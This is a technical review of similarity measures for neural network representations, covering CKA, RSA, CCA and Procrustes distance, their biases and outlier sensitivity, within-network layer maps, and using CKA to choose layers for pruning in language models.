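Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They pointed out that the numerator of linear CKA can be computed by multiplying the two networks' tables of inner products entry by entry and summing the results. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between those tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

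The Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of patterns until it fits the other as closely as possible, and then measures what is left over:

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. The term ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how much that matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. Analysts usually scale both tables to a size of 1 first, so that d² lies between 0 and 2. If one layer has fewer units, they can add columns of zeros to its table.

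| Measure | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Permutation of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Y predicting X | Only for Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Only if it keeps the same subspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | No | Yes | Only after scaling to size 1 | Yes |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

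An invertible linear map replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units, in a way that another linear map can undo. It can stretch some directions and shrink others. A rotation is an invertible linear map that mixes the units without changing any distance. All the measures in the table are invariant to rotation, so they don't depend on how a layer divides its information among individual units.

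As Khaous and Wisniewski point out, RSA is invariant to rotation when it uses Euclidean distance. This isn't true of correlation distance, because it subtracts each pattern's average over units, and a rotation can change that average.

### Ignoring the size of a direction

Consider two systems with two units each. In both, the first unit distinguishes dogs from cars and the second distinguishes black from white.

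| Picture | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Black dog | (5, 1) | (1, 5) |
| White dog | (5, −1) | (1, −5) |
| Black car | (−5, 1) | (−1, 5) |
| White car | (−5, −1) | (−1, −5) |

Dividing system A's first unit by 5 and multiplying its second by 5 gives system B. This is an invertible linear map, so CCA gives a perfect score, and regression predicts either system perfectly from the other.

But system A groups the pictures by category, and system B groups them by colour. In A, the two dogs are 2 apart and the black dog is 10 from the black car. In B, those two distances are swapped.

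| Measure | Similarity of A and B |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 |
| CCA | 1 |
| RSA, cosine similarity of squared distances | 0.56 |
| RSA, Spearman's rho | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.08 |

Rho is as high as 0.50 because pictures that differ in both category and colour are furthest apart in each system. The distance for those pairs is 10.2, barely more than 10, but a rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances.

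Researchers disagree about whether A and B should count as the same, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes both sides. One argument for counting them as the same is that the next layer could undo any invertible linear map by changing its weights, leaving the network's output unchanged. CCA's invariance to such maps would then be desirable.

Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against using similarity measures that are invariant to invertible linear maps, such as CCA. One is that if a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, an invertible linear map can usually turn its activations into any other set of activations for those stimuli. A measure with this invariance then gives the same score to every such layer, whatever the layer has learned. For example, CCA can't distinguish between layers of 4,096 units when it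 compares their responses to only 100 photographs.

The other argument is that the amount of variance along a direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and the scale of the activations affects how a network trains. CCA would give the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their largest components as to a pair that match only in their smallest.

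Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another copy should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the matching layer in 99.3% of cases, regression in 45.4%, SVCCA in at most 15.1% and CCA in at most 10.6%. But in transformers, every measure found a substantial share of the matches, and the version of CCA with squared correlations was among the best.

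### When RSA and CKA are the same

RSA and CKA usually give different numbers. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that most of the difference disappears if RSA includes a centring step.

The proof starts from the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns x and y:

‖x − y‖² = x·x + y·y − 2(x·y)

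To centre an RDM, the analyst subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. If the entries are squared Euclidean distances, x·x − 2x·y + y·y, centring removes x·x, which is constant along each row, and y·y, which is constant along each column. This leaves −2 times the centred inner product. The factor of −2 cancels when two centred RDMs are compared by cosine similarity, so the score equals linear CKA.

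RSA and linear CKA therefore give the same score when RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres each whole RDM, and compares them by cosine similarity. In the example with dogs and cars, centring lowers the cosine from 0.56 to 0.08, which is the CKA score.

Without centring, the cosine similarity between two dissimilarity matrices tends to be high because distances can't be negative. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three stimuli in two dimensions where CKA is 0 but the uncentred cosine is about 1/3, the lowest value it can take there. Williams leaves open whether RSA should always include centring. The equivalence proof doesn't cover RSA with Spearman's rho, the most common form, so that form remains a separate measure.

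The proof extends to nonlinear CKA, which replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity between patterns, commonly one that falls off quickly with distance. That version is equivalent to RSA with centring and distances that level off, so a very large distance counts about as much as a large one.

RSA and CKA often lead to similar conclusions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how similarly people's brains respond to scenes, region by region. The regional scores from CKA correlated at 0.91 with those from RSA using Pearson correlations. But CKA gave higher scores in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower ones in early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant directions. Replacing Pearson with Spearman correlations in RSA barely changed the results (a correlation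 of 0.99).

### Why CKA is too high with few stimuli

Suppose two layers contain nothing but independent random noise. Their similarity should be 0. But the inner product of a pattern with itself is a sum of squares, so it is always positive, while the inner products between different patterns scatter around 0. Both tables of inner products therefore have large entries on the diagonal, which CKA counts as agreement. For n stimuli and layers with p and q units, the score is approximately

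√[p/(p + n) × q/(q + n)]

With 100 photographs and 4,096 units in each layer, two layers of pure noise score about 0.98. With 10,000 photographs, they score about 0.29.

The bias also distorts comparisons between layers of different widths. With 100 photographs and a brain region of 300 voxels, a noise layer with 4,096 units would score about 0.86 against noise in that region, and one with 512 units about 0.79. An analyst looking for the best-matching layer would choose the wider one only because it has more units.

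The correction uses an unbiased estimate of the agreement, which leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the remaining terms. Kornblith and colleagues had mentioned such an estimate, published in 2007, but used the ordinary one in their formula for CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a corrected score near 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the correction to comparisons between networks and brains, where there are often more recording channels than stimuli.

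Ordinary RSA avoids this bias because it leaves out the diagonal. The rank correlation between the RDMs of two independent noise layers is 0 on average.

### Early tests against what networks do

A similarity measure can be mathematically sound and still miss differences that affect a network's behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) looked for such failures in CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. It did not test RSA. Most of the experiments used BERT, a family of language models from 2018, and the rest used small image classifiers.

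In one experiment, pairs of BERT models differed only in their random starting weights. Projection-weighted CCA put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first model, as one would hope.

In another experiment, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and checked when each similarity measure detected the change. They counted a change as detected once it exceeded the usual difference between two models with different starting weights. They measured the damage by training a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, where chance accuracy is 50%.

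| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (from 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA's formula makes it insensitive to directions in which layers vary little. If two layers vary in the same directions but by different amounts, their Procrustes distance depends on the differences between those amounts. CKA instead depends on products of the squared amounts, so the directions with the most variation dominate.

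Ding and colleagues then tested how well each measure ranked models by their functional differences. When the models varied in layer depth and starting weights, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.91 with differences in classifier accuracy on the reviews, compared with 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. With deleted components, CKA's correlation fell to 0.75, while the other two reached 0.86 and 0.87. They also tested language models on unusual inputs. When the models differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, the correlations with differences in accuracy ranged from 0.46 for CKA to 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA. When the seed for the initial training varied as well, none of the three measures did well, and the highest correlation for sentences involving numbers was 0.12.

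According to Khaous and Wisniewski, MohammadReza Davari and colleagues found a related weakness in 2022 when they showed that CKA can be manipulated to take arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

In the example with dogs and cars, suppose the layer after system A uses only the first unit, to tell dogs from cars. Multiplying the second unit by 25 has no effect on the output, but the CKA between the original and the altered system is 0.08. The altered system is system B scaled up by 5, so RSA gives the same low scores as before. Any measure sensitive to the size of a direction has this problem when the network doesn't use that direction.

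### Larger comparisons

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 similarity measures, including RSA, on 14 network architectures for images, language and graphs (data about connected items, such as papers that cite each other). Their benchmark has six tests. Two check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy or in individual outputs between models with different random seeds. Three check whether the scores separate groups of models trained differently: with correct or random labels, with or without a misleading shortcut in the data, and with more or less distortion of the inputs. The last checks whether layers become less similar as the distance between them grows.

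No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For images, the best overall was Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure that counts how many nearest neighbours each stimulus has in common in the two systems. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. RSA did not stand out overall, but the results for ResNet18, a small image classifier, show that this average hides large differences between tests:

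| Test on ResNet18 | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | Regression | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Differences in individual outputs | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correct or random labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut in the data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Distorted training inputs | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
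| Order of the layers | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The first two rows and the last are correlations. The others measure how cleanly the scores separate the groups, where 1 is perfect. RSA was excellent at recovering the order of the layers but almost useless for predicting which networks would differ in accuracy. Those networks differed only in their random seeds, so there may have been little to detect. Apart from the layer test, the benchmark uses only each network's last hidden layer.

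In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of models, with 19 image models, some of them untrained, and 20 sets of pictures. For each model, they trained a linear readout to classify the pictures, then compared the models by their answers and errors. They then tested whether models with similar representations also behaved similarly.

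The correlation with behaviour was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for regression and 0.22 for CCA. The low figure for regression is a concern because neuroscientists commonly use regression to compare networks with brains. Bo and colleagues attribute it to the flexibility of the fit, since regression can predict an untrained network's activations quite well from a trained network's. Their behavioural results assume a linear readout, though, and a different readout might favour other measures.

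They also tested how well each measure separates groups of models, using d′ (d-prime), which is the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between groups, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained models with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for regression. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, separated architectures best, with a d′ of 1.61. But the models' behaviour hardly differed by architecture (a d′ of 0.61 at most), so a measure that separates architectures well may be picking up differences that have little effect on what the models do.

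In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) judge similarity measures by how well they separate model families. They compared 35 image models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels.

| Measure | Average d′ | Average silhouette score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.79 | 0.51 | 0.912 |
| Soft matching | 3.61 | 0.29 | 0.909 |
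| Procrustes | 3.20 | 0.21 | 0.899 |
| Regression | 2.38 | 0.13 | 0.811 |

The silhouette score measures how much closer a model is to its own family than to another, on a scale from −1 to 1. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that two models from the same family score as more similar than two from different families.

RSA separates some model families less well than its averages suggest. It separated transformers trained without labels from the other five families with a d′ of only 0.79 to 1.88, below the value of 2 that Wu and colleagues count as strong. Some of the highest values involve families with four sizes of a single design, which should score as similar on almost any measure. The study also left out CKA.

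### Choosing a measure

Regression is good for testing whether one system's activity can be predicted from another's, for example to predict how a neuron will respond to a new picture. It is a poor test of whether two systems arrange stimuli alike, as the example of systems A and B shows. CCA makes sense only if the analyst wants to ignore any difference that an invertible linear map could remove, and has many more stimuli than units.

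RSA and CKA are both reasonable for questions about arrangement. RSA is the safer choice for brain recordings, because researchers have worked out how to remove noise from its distances, estimate a noise ceiling and test the results. A rank correlation also tolerates instruments that distort the sizes of distances. CKA has worked well for language models and for matching layers across networks, but it needs a bias correction when there are few stimuli.

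Procrustes distance is preferable to CKA when directions with less variance might matter. It is also better suited to sorting many networks into groups because it satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) argued that RSA and CKA lack the properties of a true distance and so provide no sound basis for clustering or averaging. None of these measures uses the order of events in time, so comparing how activity unfolds requires other measures.

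RSA's rank varies more between tests than any other measure's. It came first in separating model families, third in agreement with behaviour, and had no consistent rank in ReSi. The studies used different versions of RSA, which may explain some of this, but they also tested for different things. Two networks from separate families can behave almost identically, so a measure that separates families well can't be expected to agree well with behaviour too.

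## What do comparisons between a network's own layers show?

Researchers also use similarity measures to compare every layer of a single network with every other. The resulting map shows where the representation changes with depth and where it stays much the same. Researchers have used such maps to study training, compare architectures and, more recently, choose layers to delete from large language models. Deleting a layer is an intervention, so it can test conclusions that the map only suggests.

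### How to read a similarity map

To make a map, the analyst runs one set of stimuli through the network, records the activation patterns at every layer, and computes a similarity score for each pair of layers. The map is a square table like an RDM, but it has layers along both sides instead of stimuli. Most published maps use CKA. These invented scores are for a network with six layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
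|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The diagonal of the map is always 1, because it compares each layer with itself. The scores next to it compare neighbouring layers, and a low one marks an abrupt change, as between layers 2 and 3. Layers 3 to 5 form a block, in which every pair scores highly, including pairs that aren't neighbours. In some networks, the representations can instead change gradually, so that each layer resembles the next but the first and last have little in common. The map then has a bright band along the diagonal and no block.

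The measured similarity between layers also depends on where in each layer the analyst records activations. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, recorded every intermediate step of ResNets, which are image classifiers with residual connections. A residual connection adds the input of a small group of layers to the group's output, so much of the input carries over. Activations recorded just after these additions resembled each other more than they resembled the activations in between, which gave the similarity maps a checkerboard look.

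For a language model, the rows of the activation table can be tokens. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) samples 11 sites within each transformer layer, using the same token positions at every site. A 32-layer model would therefore have a map with 352 rows.

### Findings from 2017 to 2021

Researchers can also compare a network's layers with the same layers at another stage of training. *SVCCA* (2017) did this for small image classifiers and found that layers near the input reached their final representations first, although the very top layers were an exception. The paper then tested a training method that applied this finding by stopping updates to the lower layers one after another. The method saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images, which supported the finding. Ari Morcos, Maithra Raghu and Samy Bengio reported the same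 bottom-up order in recurrent networks in 2018.

Some of this order is unsurprising, because a later layer can hardly settle while its input keeps changing. SVCCA also does not account for how strongly a layer varies along the directions that SVCCA keeps, so a layer can count as settled while the distances between its patterns are still changing.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that the layers of vision transformers were more uniform than those of convolutional networks. They attributed this to self-attention, which lets a transformer combine information from the whole picture in its early layers, and to residual connections, which carry features strongly from lower to higher layers. Uniform layers might be easy to remove or reorder. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*,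 note that vision transformers tolerated such changes in earlier experiments, much as language models did in their own.

A third early finding was that further training on a new task changes mainly the later layers. Studies such as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used CKA to examine how representations change during this training. The comparison is biased towards later layers, because changing an early layer's weights alters the input to every layer after it. Later layers can therefore look the most changed even if their own weights stayed the same. The finding also doesn't hold everywhere, since Lad and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning mainly updated weights in the middle of a language model.

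### The block structure of large networks

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of many sizes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As the networks became wider or deeper, a large bright square, which they called the block structure, appeared in their maps, mostly in the last two of a ResNet's three stages of layers. When they reduced the training set, the block structure appeared in narrower networks too, so it depends on the size of the network relative to its data. It also appeared in networks without residual connections.

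One interpretation is that the layers in the block do redundant work. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer inside the block, whereas it rose steadily in networks without a block. They also deleted small groups of layers from the end of each stage, leaving the residual connections in place. In this case the map predicted the result, since deletions from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block structure but lowered it more in networks without one.

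Nguyen and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The layers outside the block were fairly similar across networks, but the layers inside it were very different. This is puzzling because one would expect networks trained on the same photographs to represent anything important in those photographs similarly.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small share of the images. In every layer inside the block, a single principal component explained most of the variance. Most test images lay close together along this component, but a few lay orders of magnitude further out. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another of the same design, which explains why blocks don't match between networks.

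Dominant images produced unusually large activations throughout the block. A plain blue image activated the first network more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white image had much less effect. When the researchers left out the 10% most dominant images and recomputed the maps without retraining the networks, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

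The evidence for redundancy is weaker because the high scores came from how the layers responded to 10% of the images and reflected little of how they responded to the other 90%. The deletion experiment still shows that some layers were dispensable, but the map alone would not have been enough to establish this.

Networks don't need a block structure to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues removed it by penalizing any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of the variance, and accuracy didn't fall. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the block structure.

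The block can also make representations seem to settle earlier in training than they do. In a network trained for 300 passes through the data, the map had nearly its final shape after 20, but the representations inside the block, and the images that dominated them, kept changing long afterwards.

### How a few stimuli dominate the score

CKA can be rewritten in terms of the two layers' principal components:

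CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i of the first layer, and uᵢ lists the positions of the stimuli along that component, scaled to length 1. For the second layer, μⱼ and vⱼ have the same meanings. If the first component explains nearly all the variance in both layers, the other terms hardly matter and

CKA ≈ (u₁ · v₁)²

A stimulus with a huge activation accounts for most of u₁. If its activation is equally extreme in both layers, u₁ and v₁ are almost identical and the score is close to 1, even if the two layers arrange the other stimuli very differently.

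In the earlier example with dogs and cars, systems A and B had a CKA of 0.08. If a fifth picture produces the pattern (50, 50) in both systems, the CKA rises to 0.98, although both systems arrange the original four pictures as before.

RSA with Spearman's rho also rises, from 0.50 to 0.89, because the new picture is in 4 of the 10 pairs. With 100 pictures, a single outlier would be in only 99 of 4,950 pairs and would barely affect rho, but it could still push CKA close to 1. Ranks give less protection when there are many outliers, because if 10% of the pictures are outliers, about 19% of the pairs include at least one.

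Outliers can also make scores too low. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes tests in which an extreme point brought two measures based on shared nearest neighbours close to zero. Standard versions of these measures find neighbours by inner product, so one point of very large magnitude can disrupt the neighbourhoods of many others.

To check for dominant stimuli, an analyst can plot the share of variance that the first principal component explains in each layer. If that share is high throughout a block, a histogram can show how the stimuli are distributed along that component. If a small group lies far from the rest, those stimuli may be dominant. The analyst should then recompute the map without them, and preferably repeat the analysis on a network trained from different starting weights.

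### Start tokens in language models

In many language models, the dominant stimulus is the first token of the text, often a marker that carries no content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that this token's activation becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than other tokens' activations, and traced the increase to a single layer. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), these large activations persist through the middle layers and fade near the output. They also occur on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

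In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on how strongly such a token shapes a layer's activations. If M is the squared length of the token's pattern and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the strongest direction in the layer accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared activation. In a text of 1,000 tokens, if the first token's pattern is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 90.9%. Unlike CKA, this calculation doesn't subtract the column means, but a token that extreme would still dominate after centring.

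To test the cause, they removed one component's contribution to the start token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, which kept that token's vector within twice the length of the others. The strong concentration of variance in the middle layers then did not appear. If the start token dominates many consecutive layers, a CKA map that includes it should show a block there, whatever those layers do with the rest of the text.

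*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging activations over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 between almost any two words, even random pairs. The researchers solved this problem by excluding the first position.

Some models need this correction more than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the enormous start-token activation that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in the same model. Perhaps the two studies sampled different tokens.

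### Phases of processing

Several studies divide a language model's layers into phases, mostly using interventions rather than similarity maps. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models retained 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but performance collapsed when the first layer was deleted or swapped. Based on these results and other measurements, they proposed four stages with fuzzy boundaries: combining tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the final prediction.

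*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reported a sharper transition near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Each transformer layer adds an update to a running total called the residual stream. Apart from the last few, the layers in the second half made much smaller updates relative to that total. Skipping one of them had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on the processing of later tokens.

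Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one of these late layers affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one. The size of a layer's update predicted its influence on other layers but not its importance for the answer. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues draw the boundaries elsewhere. They propose that a model mixes information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of its depth, compresses it until about 85%, and refines its prediction in the remaining layers. Their boundaries follow the rise and fall of the start token's activation. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also singles out a middle stage, which its analysis of representations had identified and where interventions caused the largest downstream disturbances. The broad idea of early, middle and late processing has good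 support, but the exact boundaries depend on what researchers measure.

### Can similar layers be removed?

If two neighbouring layers have nearly identical representations, the second seems to add little, and deleting it would make the model smaller and faster. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) gives this reasoning for one of its baseline methods, which uses high CKA between neighbours as evidence of redundancy.

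The inference can fail even without outliers. CKA ignores rotations, so a layer that only rotated its input would have a CKA of 1 with that input. But the next layer's weights are fitted to the rotated patterns, so removing the rotating layer would give it the wrong input. Later layers can also amplify a small change. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved that a transformer with perfect accuracy can fall to zero accuracy when it loses the layer that changes its input least.

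Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested CKA directly on seven language models. They removed groups of two to four consecutive layers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives some of the results for groups of two layers. The last column shows the correlation between each group's CKA and the perplexity after removing that group. If CKA is a useful guide to which layers can be removed, this correlation should be strongly negative.

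| Model | Perplexity of full model | After removing most similar layers | After removing least similar layers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 22.0 | 36.4 | 141.7 | −0.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 | −0.69 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 | +0.18 |

CKA predicted fairly well which layers would do more harm if removed in all five Pythia models and in OLMo. It failed in Amber, where removing the most similar pair of layers did more harm than removing the least similar pair. Removing the two most similar of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers still raised perplexity by two-thirds. The least similar groups in the Pythia models were usually near the input, so some of CKA's success may come simply from avoiding those layers.

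Kim and Lim also measured how much a layer's update changes when an earlier layer is missing. Suppose the earlier layer adds an update g₁(h) to its input h. The effect on the later layer's update is

g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

A result of zero means that the later layer makes the same update with or without the earlier one. Layers with similar representations tended to depend on each other less, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. The dependence measure ranked the damage in Amber better than CKA did, with a correlation of +0.57 for pairs (positive is better), but it was nearly useless for pairs in Pythia-1B (+0.05). A layer can depend little on its neighbours and still make a large contribution of its own.

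Hinostroza and colleagues tested a simpler measure, the cosine similarity between each token's pattern before and after a layer. Its correlation with the accuracy lost when the layer was removed was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in magnitude) and weak in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo appeared to change the patterns little, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

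The damage also depends on the task. Removing another OLMo layer reduced performance by about 41% on a set of maths problems but only about 1% on a set of coding problems. A map computed on one collection of text can't capture such differences. Csordás and colleagues cite a similar result by Andrey Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a broad multiple-choice test but harmed its maths.

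Models that control robots provide further counterexamples. In *AutoPruner* (2026), one layer had a CKA of 0.9986 with its neighbour, so it was the first candidate for deletion, but deleting it lowered the success rate to below 90%. The study then compared ways of choosing eight layers to delete. On one set of tasks, choosing layers by their measured effect on the robot's actions gave a success rate of 72%, compared with 44% for CKA and 0% for random choice. On another set, the rates were 53% for measured effects, 0% for CKA and 35% for random choice.

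CKA can still narrow the search, since making a map takes much less computation than testing every combination of layers. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses it this way for two robot-control models. It picks candidate layers from the map's bright blocks, removes them, retrains the model on a little data and checks the result.

A pruned network's accuracy needs to be tested directly because it can fall even when the remaining layers are still similar to the original's. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) compared language models with versions that had half their layers removed. The remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original models, but the pruned models' accuracy on multiple-choice science questions had fallen to chance.

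## How can RSA test what a layer encodes?

A similarity map shows where a network's representation changes, but not which properties of the input it reflects. To test that, researchers replace one of the two measured RDMs with a hypothesis RDM, a table of the distances that a theory predicts. They correlate it with each layer's RDM to find the layers that match best.

### Writing down the distances

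Any theory can serve as a hypothesis if it assigns a number to every pair of conditions.

| Hypothesis | Predicted distance between two conditions |
|---|---|
| Category | 0 if they belong to the same category, 1 if not |
| Several labels | The number of labels that apply to only one of them |
| Position | The difference between their positions in the text or picture |
| Syntax | 1 minus the share of grammatical structure they have in common |
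| Task symmetry | 0 if the task treats them as equivalent, 1 if not |

The labels can also come from study participants. Jozwik and colleagues asked 15 people to describe 92 pictures and a second group of 14 to judge which descriptions applied to each picture. After merging labels that nearly always occurred together, they had 114 category labels, each with its own RDM of zeros and ones. The sum of those RDMs predicts graded distances, so two dogs can be closer to each other than a dog is to a bird.

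*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) tests a simple category hypothesis on language models. The models attempted 400 abstract reasoning problems, 50 for each of eight types of pattern. The hypothesis RDM put pairs of problems of the same type at distance 0 and all other pairs at 1. Its correlation with each layer's RDM was negligible in the early layers, peaked on average 47.5% of the way through the network, and then declined. Models with a higher peak solved more of the problems (r = 0.71).

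A peak like this identifies the layer whose geometry best matches the hypothesis, but the hypothesis may still be the wrong explanation, because another property of the stimuli might predict nearly the same distances.

### When two hypotheses overlap

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a layer separates fruit from tools, using pictures of an apple, an orange, a hammer and a saw. Fruit tends to be round and tools long, so the analyst also measures how different the shapes are. These are invented numbers:

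| Pair | Layer distance | Category hypothesis | Visual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple and orange | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| hammer and saw | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| apple and hammer | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| orange and hammer | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| apple and saw | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| orange and saw | 11 | 1 | 6 |

The average layer distance is 4 within categories and 10 between them. The layer's RDM has a Pearson correlation of 0.973 with visual difference and 0.795 with the category hypothesis. Because these two predictors correlate with each other at 0.816, the apparent category effect may reflect visual difference.

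A partial correlation measures how well the layer and the category hypothesis agree once visual difference has explained what it can. With L for the layer, C for category and V for visual difference, it is

r(L, C given V) = (r_LC − r_LV × r_CV) / √[(1 − r_LV²)(1 − r_CV²)]

The numerator is 0.795 − 0.973 × 0.816, which is zero apart from rounding, so the whole category effect was a by-product of shape. The partial correlation with visual difference, given category, is 0.93.

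Multiple regression leads to the same conclusion. The analyst predicts the layer's distances from a weighted sum of the hypothesis RDMs, and here the best weights are 0 for category and 2 for visual difference. Regression is more convenient when there are many hypotheses. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) regresses each brain RDM on the RDMs of two layers from the same model, and uses partial correlations to isolate the contribution of each of three stages in the model's training.

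Neither method can control for a property that the analyst didn't measure well. If the visual RDM is based on pixel differences, it will miss much of what makes an apple look like an orange, and the leftover shape similarity will count as a category effect. If two hypotheses overlap almost completely, little is left to separate them, and a few noisy distances can decide the result. It is better to choose stimuli that reduce the overlap, for example by adding a banana and a round tape measure.

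### Early studies of language models

To test hypotheses about syntax, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, measured the similarity of two sentences by how many fragments their grammatical trees shared. They removed the words from the trees so that shared vocabulary couldn't raise the similarity. In a 24-layer version of BERT, the match with syntax peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on the settings. The best layer reached a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the best layer of an untrained copy and 0.18 for plain word counts, so more than half the apparent match with syntax was available without any learned grammar.

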